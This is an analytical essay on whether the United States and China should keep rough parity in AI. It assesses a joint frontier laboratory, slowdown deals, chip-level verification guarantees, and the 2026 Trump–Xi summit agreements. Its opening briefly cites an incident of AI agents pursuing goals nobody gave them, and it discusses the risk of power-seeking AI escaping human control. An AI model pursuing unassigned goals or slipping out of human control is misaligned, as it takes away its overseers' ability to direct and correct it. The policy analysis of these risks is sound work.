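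There is still disagreement about how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but they had no record of similar cases to base a forecast on. The Hugging Face incident is more concrete evidence that AI agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, though it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system.

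Both countries would suffer if either lost control of superintelligence, but fear of each other can outweigh their common interest in caution. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Parity would weaken this temptation if both governments expected the tie to last. If each thought the other was about to pull ahead, neither would dare to slow down, and the tie could be more dangerous than a comfortable lead.

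Rendall and his co-authors recommend that the United States make its own AI safer and do safety research with China. Shared research would make it more likely that whichever country finished first knew how to align its system, so it would help whether the two countries were tied or one was ahead.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and that if they avoided them, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. But both outcomes are also possible for American AI, and Bauschard is right to ask why anyone should assume that the United States would stay in control of it.

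### Who would hold power

If people do keep control of AI, the outcome depends largely on which people. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power indefinitely. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules that govern it. Both worry about a dominant China, and rough parity, while it lasted, would protect the United States from Chinese dominance. Parity would give less protection to smaller countries that have neither advanced AI nor nuclear weapons, because China could still pressure them. They could turn to the United States for help, though, which would be impossible if China dominated everyone.

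An unchecked United States would be dangerous too. Rendall and his co-authors point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Amodei also recognises that democracies could abuse powerful AI. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) described in January, he supported new laws to protect civil liberties, and great caution about surveillance technology and autonomous weapons. Anthropic has told its customers not to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, two limits that an article from Fudan University calls its primary red lines. But these rules don't bind the government's other suppliers, and the surveillance rule doesn't protect people in other countries.

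Parity would prevent the United States from dominating China, but it would not prevent an American president from using AI against Americans. To control its own citizens, a government needs only AI that can read their messages and do the work of officials, police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse to obey, even if a rival has better AI. A model a year behind the frontier might be enough.

Parity could therefore leave the world with two governments that neither foreigners nor their own people could remove. It might make both governments more secure, since neither would have to fear coercion from abroad, and each could use the rivalry to justify emergency powers at home. Supporters of a decisive American lead could object that parity abandons the Chinese people to such a government, and that only a dominant democracy could free them. To free them, the United States would have to overcome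 a nuclear power without a catastrophic war, and then not rule them itself. If the United States became authoritarian, no other country could resist it.

With two powers, some people would at least have somewhere to flee. Each government would also have some incentive not to drive away its best scientists, because it might then fall behind the other. That incentive would weaken as AI took over more of the research. Both countries would still need legal limits on the use of AI against citizens, and a balance of power between them gives neither government a reason to adopt any.

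## How the two sides could be kept level

Nobody planned the present near-tie between American and Chinese AI, and a new chip rule or one good research idea could end it. A government that wanted the tie to last would need an arrangement that gave both sides a reason to take part and exposed cheating before the cheater gained an advantage. Most proposals share the difficulty that the leading country has to give something up.

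### A joint laboratory at the frontier

Goldstein and Salib, who think evenly matched rivals should stop racing, want the United States and China to set up a joint AI laboratory, run by one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control equally and split the profits equally as tax revenue. Both countries would get the best AI at about the same time, so neither could exploit a new capability before the other caught up, and neither would have a reason to attack early for fear of the other's breakthrough.

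The plan works only while the laboratory stays ahead of everyone else, because each government would worry that the other was racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib think checking for this is feasible, since only the best models matter and building them takes large, conspicuous industrial facilities. If both countries were confident that the joint laboratory had the best model, they would need to know much less about other models.

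To create that confidence, the United States would have to give up far more than China. Suppose the United States has seven times as much computing power, and each country gives the laboratory the same fraction of its chips. If each gives 11 percent, the laboratory has as much computing power as China kept. Matching what the United States kept takes 47 percent, and having twice as much takes 64 percent. So the laboratory could easily outpace a secret Chinese project, but China could be sure it would outpace a secret American one only if the United States handed over most of its AI chips, nearly all of which belong to private companies.

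The laboratory would also make cheating easier. People from both countries would know how the best model worked, so a government that decided to race alone would start at the frontier. The country with more chips could still run more copies of the shared model.

Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear forces and checked each other's compliance, as a precedent for inspections. They acknowledge that the checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and conclude that the United States and China should work harder to settle other disputes, including Taiwan. But the example also shows that an unrelated dispute can destroy an inspection system. If a crisis over Taiwan closed the joint laboratory, whichever country had the data centres on its soil could keep them. The two countries could split the machines evenly, but each would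 then have half of a frontier laboratory to use in a race.

### Trading throttling for a slowdown

A less ambitious deal would leave each country with its own AI companies and slow them all down. Salib and Goldstein's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) starts from the premise that China won't accept a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. It therefore argues that the United States should seek a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI industry to get it. In effect, Washington would offer not to restrict the trade that industry depends on, and both countries would slow down in return.

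Some people in Beijing may associate arms control deals with losing. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), the columnist Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, and arms control didn't bring down the Soviet Union.

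Countries have accepted second place before, though not permanently. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

The terms of a slowdown agreement determine whether it keeps China in second place. Suppose American models are 8 points ahead on the Epoch index, both countries gain 14 points a year without a deal, and China could keep up that pace without newer American models to copy.

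| Terms of the deal | What happens to China's 8-point deficit |
|---|---|
| Both countries slow to 7 points a year | It stays at 8 points, now worth 14 months of progress instead of seven |
| Only the United States slows to 7 points a year | It disappears after 14 months |
| Neither may go beyond today's best American model | It disappears after seven months |
| Neither may go more than 14 points beyond that model | It disappears after 19 months |

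An equal speed limit on AI progress would preserve the American lead, so by Salib's premise China would refuse it. A common ceiling would lead to a tie, but the United States could still break the deal faster. If the United States could train a forbidden model in one month using all its chips, China, with a seventh as many, would need seven months.

The threat of throttling is strongest where China has no good substitute, as with advanced chips and the machines that make them. But the United States already restricts those, so Beijing might doubt that a deal would bring it any relief, or that refusing one would make things much worse. China can also retaliate. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get Chinese shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals back to what it called appropriate levels. Carrying out the threat would also push China further behind, which parity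 is meant to prevent.

If Washington gave China chips in exchange for slowing down, it couldn't take them back if China later sped up again. It could instead rent China computing power in American data centres and cut off access if China cheated, though China might not want its AI industry to depend on machines that Washington could switch off.

Neither side could easily tell whether the other was cheating on a deal to pace AI development, because a company can slow its public releases while its internal research continues at full speed. The deal would probably have to limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used for training.

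### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building verification into AI chips. A chip would come with a "guarantee processor" that could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do, or enforce agreed rules on it. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor, and the device would disable itself if someone tampered with it.

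Aarne and Petrie write that such chips could help guarantee the balance of power, among other things. For example, the United States and China could each agree to a limit on the computing power used to train a model, and use the chips to prove they had kept to it. Each government would give up some freedom over its own chips in return for evidence about the other's.

China would have little reason to trust a guarantee processor that an American company had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest using open designs that experts from many countries can review, or developing a new one jointly. If neither were possible, countries could put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock whenever their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10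 percent, which Aarne and Petrie don't think would rule the idea out. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in one might let a bloc restrict the other's chips.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of the major blocs on site, independent testing, and detailed examination of perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If *n* devices were compromised, the chance of examining at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^*n*.

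| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Inspectors still have to recognise a compromised device when they examine one. If they miss half the compromised devices they examine, their chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63 percent to 39 percent.

The sample therefore defends well against a country that wants thousands of unrestricted chips to train a frontier model in secret. It offers almost no protection against theft, since Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. Secret training by the leader is a greater danger to parity than theft by the follower, which would narrow the gap.

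Chips without guarantee processors are harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie want a registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to search for hidden stockpiles. But smugglers have already taken an uncertain number of chips into China, so the registry would be missing many chips from the start. Those chips would matter less as they wore out and newer ones outperformed them, but that would take years.

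A limit on computing power also doesn't restrict how efficiently a country uses it. If American algorithms were twice as efficient as Chinese ones, equal limits would in effect give the United States twice as much compute. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds that determine which chips the rules cover, and governments would have to do the same for limits on training. But the country that benefited from the old limits could refuse to change them.

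They also assume that the threat of retaliation will deter any cheating that inspectors can detect. That is reasonable if cheating takes years to yield an advantage, but much less reasonable if a few weeks of unrestricted training could produce a decisive lead.

### Leaks and open models

Leaks and open models already help keep the two sides level. American companies lose ideas when staff change jobs and when rivals train on their models' answers. OpenAI claimed, without publishing its evidence, that DeepSeek had made its first reasoning model partly by distilling GPT-4o, that is, by training the new model to imitate it. American companies can in turn learn from the open models that Chinese companies release.

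The advantages of this arrangement are that neither government has to trust the other, persuade a legislature or admit that it is helping a rival. They also don't have to look for cheating, since neither has promised anything.

For the same reason, either side can stop whenever it likes. American companies are already getting better at blocking copying, and a Chinese company that took the lead could stop releasing its best models. A leader has the strongest incentive to prevent copying after a breakthrough, when a follower most needs to copy.

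A US government could deliberately keep the gap small by tolerating some Chinese copying of American AI. But security loose enough for Chinese companies to learn from American ones might also let criminals or North Korea steal a dangerous model. Leaks also help the follower catch up without slowing the leader, so they would not help if both countries were already going too fast.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

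President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. According to the White House fact sheet on the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and is the name Trump prefers because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

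The White House made these measures sound more substantial than some American officials did. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the meeting brought "no specific new AI developments". Before the talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

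In the Chinese account, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and prevent the misuse of AI, and thought the two countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Both governments said they would build their relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Wang defined fairness to include "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage".

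Taken literally, that phrase rules out a bid for a decisive strategic advantage, and it is the closest either government came to endorsing parity. But Wang was describing the whole relationship, not AI specifically, and the word "fairness" appears without a definition in the passage that The Korea Times quotes from the American fact sheet. China also gives up little by accepting the principle while it is behind.

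In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The term comes from nuclear strategy, but here it also covers trade, drugs and online fraud.

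Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement. The leaders also discussed superintelligence without defining it, and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

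None of the reported agreements limits, shares or measures either country's AI capability. The incident channel could still help preserve existing parity. If Chinese intelligence reported that an American company was about to make a breakthrough, Beijing could use the channel to ask about it before considering sabotage. But Washington would have to be willing to answer, and it has not publicly promised to discuss such matters.

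### Who has to give up ground

Governments can cooperate on AI without changing the balance between them. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States has an interest in working with China on safety even if it never trusts China, shares a frontier model or slows down. For example, both countries would benefit from containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. This cooperation is much easier to negotiate than parity because the leader gives up none of its lead, so it doesn't keep the two countries level.

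Any arrangement that closes the gap requires the leader to give something up. The United States would have to contribute most of the chips to a joint laboratory, wait for China under a common ceiling, or let foreigners check how its companies use their hardware. Such concessions are hard to defend in American politics. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) accuses the Trump administration of claiming to win the race while giving China the tools to catch up. Bonnie Jenkins was the State Department's senior arms control official under President Biden, so she is not hostile to agreements with rivals. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, makes a similar complaint.

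Still, the administration they criticise has given up some of the American lead. CNAS (2025), the think tank that published *Noteworthy*, pointed out that Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China while his National Security Strategy called for "technological preeminence". These sales narrowed China's disadvantage in computing power, and China promised no restraint in return. A president can evidently let a rival gain on the United States for commercial reasons, but no recent administration has proposed doing so openly to keep the two countries level.

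The Cold War suggests when a US government might accept parity. In 1972 an interim agreement let the Soviet Union keep more long-range missiles than the United States. Congress approved it but asked that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Two years later, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. An American president could defend equal limits, but by then the Soviet Union had already built enough weapons to match the United States. If that precedent holds, Washington is more likely to accept parity after China has caught up than to help China catch up.

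If the ceiling were set above both countries' present level, the leader would have to give up less at the start. With a ceiling 14 points above today's best model, American companies could keep advancing for a year without losing their lead. They would then have to stop for seven months while China caught up. By the time they had to stop, the United States might have a different president, the next model might be ready to train, and the companies could say exactly what they were giving up.
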